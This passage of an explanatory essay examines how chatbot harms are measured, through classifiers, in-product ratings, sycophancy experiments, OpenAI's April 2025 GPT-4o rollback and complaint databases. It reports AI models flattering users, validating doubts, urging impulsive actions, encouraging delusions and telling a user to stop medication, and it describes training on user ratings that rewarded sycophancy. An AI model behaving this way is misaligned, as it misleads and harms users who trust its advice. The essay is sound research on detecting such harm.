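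The missed cases are harder to study because there are only 100 among 994,105 unflagged conversations, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one. If the classifier produces a score, researchers can oversample conversations just below the threshold and weight the results to correct for this. They need permission to read any of these conversations, which is probably why Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on conversations that users had submitted as feedback.

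A second classifier can also remove false alarms. If it checked the 5,895 flagged conversations with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, it would keep 810 real cases and about 250 false ones, raising precision from 15% to 76%. This assumes that the two classifiers' errors are unrelated. Two similar models might both misclassify dialogue from a user's novel as a confession, in which case the second would remove few of the first's false alarms.

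### Rates of actualised harm

When a conversation showed moderate or severe potential for harm, Sharma and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.5 to look for signs that harm had followed. Such signs included a user acting on a false belief (reality distortion) or sending a message that the AI had drafted and then regretting it (action distortion). They found actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, actualised action distortion in 0.018%, and no actualised value judgement distortion.

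They argue that these rates are likely lower bounds. Some users never realise anything went wrong. In most cases of actualised reality distortion, users still held the belief at the end of the conversation, even after losing money or damaging a relationship. Others, like Dana, realise only later, and the study would have missed them unless they said so in the same conversation. The classifier may also have missed cases like hers because it did not look for actualised harm in conversations with only mild potential.

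All these gaps lower the count, but false positives raise it, so the rates are lower bounds only if false positives are few. The 0.018% rate for action distortion corresponds to about 270 conversations, out of roughly 13,000 with moderate or severe potential. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of those 13,000 as showing signs of harm, it would produce about 260 false cases, nearly the whole count. The result for reality distortion is more robust, because its 720 or so cases come from about 7,200 conversations, and the classifier would have to wrongly flag about 10% of them to produce the same count.

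Sharma and colleagues had only a handful of real examples to test these classifiers on, because actualised cases are so rare. They point out that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many spurious cases when they searched a larger set of conversations for these examples. The third classifier found no cases in almost 7,900 conversations, which also suggests that the method does not flag harm at random, although that classifier used a different prompt. The rates are probably too low, but the evidence for this is stronger for reality distortion than for action distortion. The published margins of error do not help settle this, because they account only for sampling error.

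### Counting from clusters

In guidance published in August 2026, Anthropic warns against using clusters to estimate prevalence, although each cluster comes with a description and a number of conversations.

One reason is that, as mentioned earlier, models tend to invent problems when a question demands one for every conversation. In Anthropic's example, a model that has to state every user's attitude to running might conclude that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running. Anthropic strongly recommends against drawing conclusions about harm from such questions.

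The simplest way to keep the model from inventing problems is to let it answer "nothing notable" or "n/a". Another is to run a separate classifier first and cluster only the conversations it flags, as Sharma and colleagues did. Using both is safer, because if only 15% of the flagged conversations are real cases, a model that has to name a problem will still invent one for the other 85%.

Cluster descriptions also tend to be exaggerated. A researcher can check for this by having the model rate each conversation on a fixed severity scale and publishing the share of conversations at each level beside the cluster's name.

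The number of conversations in a cluster depends partly on how the model words its descriptions. In a sample with 900 conversations about confronting a relative and 600 about disputing a bill, the model might describe some of the first group as "writing firm messages" and others as "setting family boundaries". The algorithm might then split that group into clusters of 500 and 400, making disputed bills appear to be the most common topic. Counting with fixed categories, as Anthropic recommends, avoids this.

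Sharma and colleagues mostly counted with fixed categories, but one of their findings depends on cluster sizes. To compare how reality distortion came about, they had a model code 132 cluster descriptions and weighted each by the number of conversations in the cluster. The most common mechanism was *sycophantic validation*, in which the AI flatters users by agreeing with them. This ranking is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than the severity rates because the method treats every conversation in a cluster as showing whatever the cluster's description mentions.

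Clusters can, however, help researchers find errors that are not visible in a rate. One classifier was supposed to detect users who treated the AI as an authority over them, but in the second most common pattern among the flagged conversations, users instead made the AI call them "Master". The reported rate of authority projection therefore includes many conversations that do not fit its definition.

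### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the first figure into 560,000 people, based on 800 million weekly users. On the same basis, each of the other two comes to 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so adding the three numbers would count some people more than once.

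OpenAI started with "taxonomies", detailed guides to sensitive conversations and to good and bad replies. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions, and an automated system then looked for matching conversations. OpenAI says it accepted some false positives to avoid missing too many real cases, but it did not publish the system's sensitivity or specificity, so outsiders cannot apply the Rogan–Gladen correction. The post reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether a reply was desirable, not whether a user showed signs of illness.

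False positives could affect the estimates for users more than those for messages. In mid-2025, ChatGPT users sent an average of about 26 messages a week. Suppose the system wrongly flagged one message in 100,000. That would be 0.001% of messages, a tenth of the 0.01% that OpenAI reported for psychosis or mania. But over a week of 26 messages, it would wrongly flag about 0.026% of users, more than a third of the reported 0.07%. This assumes that one flagged message is enough to count a user, and OpenAI has not said whether it is.

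Even a perfect count of distressed users would include people ChatGPT had not harmed because, as OpenAI notes, some users of any widely used product will have symptoms of mental illness. Estimating harm also requires knowing how often ChatGPT replied badly to these users. OpenAI estimated that a model update had reduced the rate of undesirable replies by 65% for both mental health and suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It did not publish the rates in ordinary use before and after the update. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, and the number of people receiving bad advice would be very different in each case.

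Georgetown Law (2025) published a critique by three former US consumer-protection officials a week after OpenAI released its estimates. They objected that OpenAI had not described its method in detail, committed to regular updates, or explained why it chose these categories and left out others such as substance abuse. The last objection is only partly fair. OpenAI did not mention substance abuse, but it did explain that it began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common and intense emergencies, and that its work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression.

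The criticism about updates is stronger. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gave a new total of more than 900 million weekly users but no new prevalence estimates. Applying the 0.07% rate to that total gives 630,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only if the rate stayed the same while both the users and the model changed. Even new estimates might not show whether things had improved, because OpenAI warned that future measurements might not be comparable.

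OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a system that writes short safety notes about rare, high-risk conversations and keeps them for a limited time, so that ChatGPT can recognise danger in a later conversation. OpenAI reported that this improved replies in tests. The paper contains no new prevalence estimates either, but a similar system could help to count people whose risk becomes visible only across several conversations, whom the study of Claude could not detect.

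According to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October. The estimates from 2025 had not separated teenagers from adults.

### Comparing domains as the mix of uses changes

An overall rate combines very different kinds of conversation. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software development. Software was involved in about 40% of all conversations, which lowered the overall rate. Based on the number of conversations with each kind of distortion, between 0.9% and 1.9% of all conversations had at least one of the three kinds.

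The ranking changes for actualised harm. According to the charts in Anthropic's summary, society and culture had the highest rate, at about 0.65%, followed by relationships and lifestyle at 0.57% and health at 0.34%. Relationships may rank lower here because a message to a relative does its damage after the conversation has ended, whereas users can express a new belief during it.

The overall rate of harm is the average of the rates in each domain, weighted by each domain's share of conversations. It can therefore change when only the shares change, and these shifts can be large. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) uses OpenAI's data to report that practical advice has overtaken writing as the most common use of ChatGPT. If harm had occurred in 2% of writing requests and 0.5% of all others throughout this period, the overall rate would have fallen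 from 1.01% to about 0.82%, a drop of almost a fifth, even though no kind of request had become safer.

The change can also go the other way. In the next example, a chatbot has only technical and personal conversations, and people start using it more for personal matters.

| | Technical | Personal | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of harm in both years | 0.2% | 8% | |
| Share of conversations, year 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.98% |
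| Share of conversations, year 2 | 80% | 20% | 1.76% |

The overall rate rises by 80% while the rate in each domain stays the same. If the company had improved its model and cut the rate in personal conversations from 8% to 6%, the overall rate would still have risen, to 1.36%.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when comparing death rates in countries with younger and older populations. They use *direct standardisation*, which here means applying each year's rates to one fixed mix of conversations. With the mix from year 1, the standardised rate falls from 0.98% to 0.78%, correctly showing that the model became safer. The unadjusted rate is still the right one for planning how many conversations need a safeguard, because the additional personal conversations are real.

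Standardisation depends on the choice of categories because it misses changes within them. Conversations in a "relationships" domain, for example, could shift from gift ideas to divorces without changing the domain's share. Researchers can also compare rates within each domain. Sharma and colleagues did this for a rise they saw in rated conversations, and found that rates had also risen within the high-risk domains, so the changing mix of domains could not explain all of the increase.

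The mix of conversations matters just as much when comparing companies, since a chatbot could look more dangerous simply because a smaller share of its conversations are about software. Software development accounted for about 40% of Claude conversations, while Rijo puts coding at 4.6% of ChatGPT requests. If software conversations were harmless and everything else about Claude's traffic stayed the same, reducing their share from 40% to 4.6% would raise the overall rate of harm by almost 60%. The two shares are only roughly comparable, because Sharma and colleagues counted conversations rather than requests and let each conversation belong to several domains.

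A fair comparison between companies requires the same prompts and domains for each, which is partly why Sharma and colleagues published their prompts. It also requires a separate error rate for each domain. A classifier with 99.9% specificity on coding and 99% on fiction would flag harmless conversations ten times as often in fiction, so fiction would appear ten times as harmful even if neither domain contained any harm.

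## Interpreting ratings given inside the product

Ratings record users' own opinions of a conversation, unlike the labels a classifier assigns. Companies use ratings to compare models, to train new ones and sometimes to study how harm changes over time. Ratings can mislead in each of these uses because harm does not reliably lower them and only some users give them.

### What a thumbs-up measures

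A thumbs-up means that a user was satisfied at the moment of clicking. Harmful replies can get more of them if the same feature of a reply both pleases the user and causes the harm. Suppose Dana asks an AI to draft a message to her brother after an argument. A draft that takes her side pleases her more than one that asks how he sees things, but it is also more likely to end with him refusing to speak to her.

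The share of thumbs-up ratings also depends on which users click. Suppose 10,000 users each have one conversation and 9,000 of them are satisfied. If 1% of satisfied users and 3% of dissatisfied users click, the company receives 90 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, which is 75% approval even though 90% of users were satisfied. If dissatisfied users later tire of complaining and only 1% of them click, approval rises to 90% with no change in satisfaction.

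### Ratings of potentially harmful conversations

Sharma and colleagues ran their disempowerment classifiers on 563,612 interactions with Claude that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them. The next table compares that baseline with the ratings of conversations in which the classifiers found moderate or severe potential for harm, or signs that harm had followed.

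| Kind of distortion | Potential harm | Actualised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgement | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Action | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

A company that searched for these harms in its worst-rated conversations would therefore look in the wrong place for four of the six categories.

The lower ratings in the other two categories are weaker evidence than they seem. The classifier often identified actualised value judgement and action distortion from expressions of regret, such as a user telling Claude "you made me do stupid things". People who write that tend to press thumbs-down. For reality distortion, the signs included remarks like "you've opened my eyes", which come from people who are pleased. The ratings therefore partly repeat what users had written. They don't show how someone like Dana, who regretted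 a message but never told the chatbot, would have rated the conversation.

Sharma and colleagues describe two other limits. They treated each rating as applying to the whole conversation, although the user may have been reacting to one reply. They also could not know how the same user would have rated a different reply. The pattern held in every domain, so extra thumbs-down ratings from programmers with broken code do not explain it. But within a domain, people who bring a chatbot a painful personal problem may rate more generously than people who want gift ideas, whatever the chatbot writes. An experiment is needed to separate the effect of the reply from the effect of the person.

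### Experiments on sycophantic advice

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to receive flattering or critical advice about a quarrel. To measure how often real models flatter, they first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

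The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model set up to be either sycophantic or not.

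The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, stated source varied (801) | Own quarrel, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
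| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In all three experiments, participants gave higher ratings to the advice that made them less willing to apologise. Every participant rated the reply, so this result does not depend on who chooses to leave a rating. In an exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

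In the second experiment, participants rated the quality of the same replies 0.64 points lower when they believed an AI had written them, but Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the replies influenced them. A low rating therefore doesn't show that a reply had little influence.

Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and did not include a neutral reply, because in practice readers often took neutral replies as endorsement. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from people disliking criticism rather than enjoying flattery. This does not change which of two models a company would choose, since the flattering one gets higher ratings either way, but it matters for estimating how far a thumbs-up overstates the value of ordinary advice.

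The third experiment is closest to Dana's situation, and its effects are the smallest. The researchers heard only one side of each real conflict. Some participants may have been right, in which case greater confidence and less willingness to apologise would not be a harm. In all three experiments, the researchers measured intentions within minutes of the advice and did not follow up to see whether participants made peace.

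### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too heavily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the most detailed account of the episode.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, a set of *reward signals* scores them for qualities such as correctness, safety and appeal to users, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The relative weights of the signals shape the model's behaviour. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

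The new model did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version and the company compared their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts.

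| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Release begins |
| Friday 25 April | Release complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as intended and changes its standing instructions that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

By then, according to OpenAI, the model had been validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The product had 500 million weekly users.

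The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. If users give flattering answers higher ratings, a model trained on those ratings will flatter more and then score well when users rate it. The testers could disagree with the ratings because they judged the model against OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy.

It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and made several changes at once, including changes to how it used fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. User feedback was also part of the evidence that alerted the company to the problem over the weekend. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

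Training on human preferences doesn't always make disempowering replies more common. Sharma and colleagues tested a *preference model*, which predicts which replies people would prefer and serves as a reward signal. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude produce 32 replies to each, and examined those the preference model scored highest. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, but the result suggests that training for other aims can offset users' preference for agreement without eliminating the disempowering replies that this preference encourages.

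### Failures that users do not remark on

Users also fail to complain because they don't notice a problem. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* tried to measure how often this happens in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. It classed a failure as visible if the user reacted to it, for example by correcting the AI, showing frustration or repeating a request. A failure was invisible if the user did not react, and mixed if the user caught some problems and missed others.

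The study used Claude Opus 4.6 to assign these labels. It found failures in 62,557 conversations, of which 79% were invisible, 12% visible and 9% mixed. Many of the invisible ones involved a confident wrong answer that the user accepted, or a plausible reply to a question the user had not asked. The most common type was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves without getting what they wanted and without complaining.

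The 79% invisible share probably overstates how much users overlook. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message and so had no chance to object later. Among conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share was 50%. Walkaways are also hard to distinguish from successes, because satisfied users often leave without comment too. A user who says nothing may also have noticed the error and looked elsewhere.

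The labels themselves may be unreliable. Models first tagged each conversation with signals such as "factual error" or "user expresses frustration", and Opus 4.6 then judged the outcome from these tags alone. A second model, GPT-5.4, gave the same verdict 94% of the time, compared with 86% when both worked from the transcripts. But two models given the same short list will agree more often than two given a long conversation, whether or not the list is right. The models agreed only moderately on the "factual error" tag, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

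WildChat's conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To check whether the findings still held, the researchers had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, so the original count is a poor guide to how often current chatbots fail. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but the design made this almost certain because no user saw the new answers or could react to them. One of the four models also served as the judge. It is therefore unknown whether people now notice a larger or smaller share of failures, though the share might be smaller if the remaining errors are subtler.

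A more durable finding is that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where code that doesn't run exposes the mistake and the user is often an expert. Replies that missed the user's purpose but drew no comment were associated with creative writing. A company that ranked subjects by number of complaints would tend to find the most fault where users can check the answer, and could overlook faults in medical or personal advice that nobody has tested yet.

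### Trends in rated conversations

Sharma and colleagues also used the rated conversations to study change over time, because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The rise could mean Claude conversations became more harmful, or that users changed what they rated.

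An invented example shows how strong the second effect can be. A chatbot has 100,000 conversations in each of two years, and 1% of them are harmful. Users rate 3% of the harmful conversations in both years, but the share of harmless ones they rate falls from 1% in the first year to 0.5% in the second.

| | All conversations | Rated in year 1 | Rated in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 30 | 30 |
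| Harmless | 99,000 | 990 | 495 |
| Harmful share | 1% | 2.9% | 5.7% |

The harmful share of rated conversations nearly doubles even though the amount of harm has not changed. As with consent, the bias depends on the ratio between the two groups' response rates. That share therefore stays the same if everyone rates half as often, but changes if one group's response rate changes proportionally more than the other's.

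This ratio can be roughly estimated for Claude. By November 2025, about 5% of rated conversations showed mild reality distortion potential, compared with 1 in 60 (about 1.7%) in the random sample from December. Users would have to be about three times as likely to rate such conversations as others to produce that gap. If they had been only 1.5 times as likely a year earlier, the rated share would have been about 2.5% then, and would have doubled by November 2025 even if the true rate had not changed.

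The ratio could plausibly change because, as models improve, they make fewer basic mistakes and users have less cause to press thumbs-down on routine work. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility, and their monthly figures allow a partial check. The share of thumbs-up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, as one would expect if complaints had fallen. But if users gave the same number of thumbs-up per conversation and only complaints declined, the total number of ratings would have dropped by about 10%, which would raise a harmful share of 2.9% only to about 3.3%. Between May and July 2025, around the sharpest rise, the thumbs-up share went from 81.5% to 83.7%, which on the same assumption would increase the harmful share by less than 3% of its value.

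A drop in complaints therefore probably can't explain the trend by itself. But satisfied users may also have stopped rating routine answers, and the thumbs-up share wouldn't show whether they had. The sample size wouldn't show it either, because the researchers drew the same number of rated interactions, nearly 43,000, from each full month. To find out, we would need Anthropic to publish how often users rated different kinds of conversation.

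Several other explanations are possible. The rise coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it unfolded over months, whereas a change in the model's behaviour should appear at once. Signs of user vulnerability also rose, perhaps because people had become more willing to confide in Claude or because more vulnerable people had started giving ratings. The growth of personal topics explains at most part of the increase. Given these data, Sharma and colleagues are right not to attribute the trend to a single cause.

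They also looked for signs that users prefer disempowering conversations, by checking whether a topic drew a larger share of the ratings in months when its disempowerment rate was higher. Over about 14 months, the correlation was 0.92 for mental health and psychology and −0.92 for software development. However, any two quantities that rise steadily over the same period will be strongly correlated. Personal topics were growing while disempowerment rates rose, and software's share was shrinking, so the correlations may reflect little more than these trends.

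### Random prompts, delayed questions and regret

A company can reduce selection bias by choosing which conversations to ask about, for example by showing a rating question at the end of a random 1% of them. Many users would ignore the question, but the company could compare the conversations that got an answer with those that didn't. If users answered after 30% of the conversations that a classifier flagged as risky and 10% of the others, each answer from the second group should count three times as much. This correction would still work if response rates changed the next year, but it would not account for differences the classifier cannot detect, such as whether the user was ashamed. Clicking some existing feedback buttons shares the whole conversation, so the company should state in the question what an answer shares.

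Random selection does not fix the timing of ratings, so the company has to ask later, perhaps when the user next opens the product after a week or a month. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Sharma and colleagues suggest that AI assistants could check in with users periodically and that training could take account of long-term outcomes.

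Researchers can also use a delayed question to test how well the immediate rating detects harm. In an invented example, 1,000 users rated a drafted message, sent it, and a month later answered a question about regret.

| | Regret it | Do not regret it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up at the time | 60 | 790 | 850 |
| Thumbs-down at the time | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| Total | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

Thumbs-down ratings would be a bad way to search for harm here, because their sensitivity is only 20%: 60 of the 75 people with regrets had liked the draft. The ratings are still slightly informative, since 10% of those who disliked the draft regretted sending it, compared with 7% of those who liked it. Real figures would be less complete, because users who left the product after a bad experience would never see the question, and a longer delay before asking it gives more of them time to leave. Randomly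 varying the delay would show how quickly regret appears and how quickly people drop out.

The wording of the question matters as much as when it is asked. A user asked "Was this helpful?" is likely to judge the writing, and may still think it was good a month later. "Would you send the same message again?" asks about the decision. People also regret messages they wrote themselves, so the answers need a comparison, ideally from an A/B test that randomly assigns users to different versions of the model. If 7.5% of users regretted following one version's advice and 5% the other's, about 1,500 answers for each version would give the company an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with a large chatbot could easily collect that many. The main drawback would be waiting a month before a full release, a step that took OpenAI two days in April 2025.

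Questions about regret will still miss people who are happy with a false belief, such as the users in Anthropic's study who acted on false beliefs but rated their conversations favourably. To identify them, a company could ask about events instead of feelings, such as whether a conversation led them to spend money, stop seeing someone or change a medicine, and whether anyone they trust disagreed.

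## Collecting complaints and incident reports

People who think a chatbot did harm can complain without waiting for a company or researcher to ask, so complaints can reveal harms that nobody was looking for. But the number of complaints is a poor measure of how much harm there is, because it depends on how many people recognise a harm and are willing to report it.

### From a harm to a recorded report

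A harm appears in a count of reports only if someone notices it, attributes it to the AI and reports it, and the recipient records it. Cases drop out at every step. In the following invented example, a chatbot harms 10,000 people in each of two years, and a publicity campaign runs before the second year.

| Step | Year 1 | Cases left | Year 2 | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm occurs | | 10,000 | | 10,000 |
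| Someone notices | 40% | 4,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
| They attribute it to the AI | 50% | 2,000 | 64% | 3,200 |
| They report it | 10% | 200 | 12.5% | 400 |
| The recipient records it | 50% | 100 | 50% | 200 |

The campaign makes people a little more likely to notice harm, attribute it to the chatbot and report it, so the count doubles from 100 to 200 even though the chatbot is no more harmful. If the company had halved the harm in the second year, the count would have stayed at 100 and would not have shown the improvement.

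Harm is especially hard to notice when it affects a person's judgement. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* describes how a man named Brooks, during a delusion that a chatbot had encouraged, wrote to US and Canadian security agencies to warn them of what was coming. He had no idea that the chatbot was the problem. People who do realise what happened may be too ashamed to report it. One man told Futurism that the experience had been very isolating until he found someone else who had been through it.

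The example also assumes that every report is correct. But some people will blame a chatbot for an illness that would have developed anyway, and a publicity campaign will probably produce more of these mistaken reports too.

### Under-reporting of drug side effects

No one seems to have measured how much AI harm goes unreported, but researchers have studied underreporting in medicine for decades. In the 1960s, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark set up the first systems for reporting suspected side effects. According to *Pharmacists’ Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*, such reports are still the main way to monitor newly marketed medicines.

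Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the side effects doctors reported with those found by closer monitoring. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* gives their median estimate of the share that went unreported as 94%, with the middle half of the estimates between 82% and 98%. For specific serious reactions, the median was still 85%.

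This range makes it risky to estimate harm by multiplying the number of reports. If 82% of cases go unreported, 100 reports represent about 560 cases. At 94% they represent about 1,700, and at 98% they represent 5,000. Severe reactions can also go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches, yet *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes reached the national reporting programme. At one Australian centre, by contrast, staff reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions.

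The drug studies start from side effects that someone had already detected, so they leave out the first losses in the invented example. The comparable figure in that example is the 95% loss between the 2,000 people who attributed a harm to the chatbot and the 100 reports that resulted. The real loss for AI could easily be larger, because a patient usually has a doctor who knows about the drug and can file a report, while most chatbot users have nobody in that role.

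Medicine also shows how hard it is to interpret a trend in reports. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, reports of serious side effects to the US drug regulator rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than prescriptions. The growth in prescriptions therefore can't explain most of the rise, but riskier drugs, sicker patients or better reporting could.

### What each channel verifies

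| Channel | Who can report | What someone checks |
|---|---|---|
| Form inside the product | Users | The company can read the conversation |
| Complaint to a regulator | Anyone | Usually nothing before the complaint enters the database |
| Clinicians' notes | Patients who mention a chatbot, or their relatives | A clinician examines the patient |
| Support group | People who find the group | Varies; some members share their logs |
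| AI Incident Database | Anyone with a published account | Editors review the account |
| OECD incident monitor | Nobody directly; it uses news articles | Software classifies the coverage |

A form inside the product can connect a complaint with the exact conversation, which no other channel does routinely. The conversation doesn't show what happened afterwards. Unlike a rating button, a good form has fields for what happened, when, and to whom. People without an account can't use the form, and the company decides whether to publish the number of complaints.

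The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, accepts complaints from anyone. Gizmodo's *This was trauma by simulation* covers 93 complaints about ChatGPT from a period of about a year, ranging from trouble cancelling a subscription to delusions. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* counted about 200 complaints against major AI companies. According to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, seven complaints alleged that chatbots had caused or worsened delusions and paranoia. One came from a mother who said ChatGPT had told her son to stop taking his medication.

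Seven complaints are little evidence of how common the problem is, even if ChatGPT harmed only a few of the roughly 560,000 weekly users in OpenAI's estimate for psychosis or mania. The FTC also doesn't verify complaints before adding them to its database, so these can't be treated as confirmed cases.

Clinicians' notes provide much better evidence that someone was ill. Olsen and colleagues searched 10.7 million notes on 53,974 psychiatric patients in one Danish region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings. They found these terms in the notes of 126 patients and judged that 38 of these patients had possibly been harmed, most often through delusions (11 patients). Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example for companionship or to understand their illness.

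Dividing 38 by 53,974 gives 0.07%, which happens to match OpenAI's figure for psychosis or mania. Olsen and colleagues warn against treating their result as a rate, because clinicians had not systematically asked patients about chatbots. They also stress that the notes don't show causation, since nobody knows how these patients would have fared without a chatbot. The number of such notes rose over time, but co-author Søren Dinesen Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff in Aarhus University's *New research*. He still thinks the recorded cases are a small part of the total.

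Even a medical examination and a chat log together may not establish what caused a person's symptoms. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital with delusions and hallucinations. When they confiscated her phone, they found thousands of messages with a chatbot, which had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever and had not slept for a week, so her doctors had to investigate physical causes as well.

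### Duplicates and press coverage

One person can appear in several channels. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) had 19 participants, some of them recruited through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people emotionally harmed by AI. Journalists referred others, and some had already appeared in prominent news stories. If one of them had also complained to the FTC, adding up the channels could count that person four times.

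Press coverage makes this worse because it multiplies the records of a few cases. Suppose there are 100 cases, of which 80 produce one record each and 20 become news and produce six each. The 20 news cases then account for 120 of the 200 records, or 60%. An analyst who counted each record as a separate case would double the number of cases and, since journalists prefer dramatic stories, overestimate the share that are dramatic.

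The AI Incident Database limits this by grouping articles about the same event under one number. But grouping by event can undercount the people affected when one article covers many of them. The OECD monitor's entry on the Danish study, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), counts the study's 38 patients as one "AI Incident". Its AI-generated explanation includes the claim that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides", a causal claim that Olsen and colleagues explicitly avoided. The entry is also dated February 2026, although the notes end in June 2025, so a chart of incidents by month would put the harm in the wrong year.

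To avoid these errors, whoever runs a reporting channel should record the dates of the harm and the report separately, count the people affected, and ask what prompted the report. A sudden rise in reports about old events would then point to publicity rather than a new danger.

Finding duplicates across channels is harder because it requires identifying details. The Human Line Project had these details removed from its members' logs before Moore and colleagues received them, which protects the members but makes it harder to recognise the same person in another channel. Organisations that hold names can instead use a shared secret key to convert each name into a code, then compare only the codes.

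### Estimating unreported cases from two lists

Once duplicates can be identified, the overlap between two lists helps estimate how many cases both have missed. Ecologists developed this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose a support group has a list of 200 cases and a regulator has a list of 150, with 30 cases on both. The group's list contains 30 of the regulator's 150 cases, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all cases, there must be 200 / 0.2 = 1,000. In general, with lists of size *a* and *b* and an overlap of *m*, the estimate is

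*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*

The two lists contain 320 different people, so the estimate implies that another 680 are on neither. The 95% margin of error is about 300 in either direction, but it accounts only for random variation and assumes that the method's conditions hold.

The most important condition is that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. If the support group helps its members file complaints, the overlap might rise from 30 to 60, and the estimate would fall to 500 with no change in the number of cases. The overlap can also be too small. According to TechCrunch's *Several users reportedly complain to FTC that ChatGPT is causing psychological harm*, some people complained to the FTC because they couldn't reach OpenAI. If the lists came from OpenAI and the FTC, these people would be only on the FTC's. If this cut the overlap from 30 to 10, the estimate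 would rise to 3,000.

Publicity breaks the condition even if the two organisations never communicate. In another invented example, 100 of 1,000 cases are in the news. Each of these has an 80% chance of being on each list, and each of the other 900 has a 10% chance.

| | List A | List B | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicised cases | 80 | 80 | 64 | 100 |
| Other cases | 90 | 90 | 9 | 900 |
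| All cases together | 170 | 170 | 73 | 396 |

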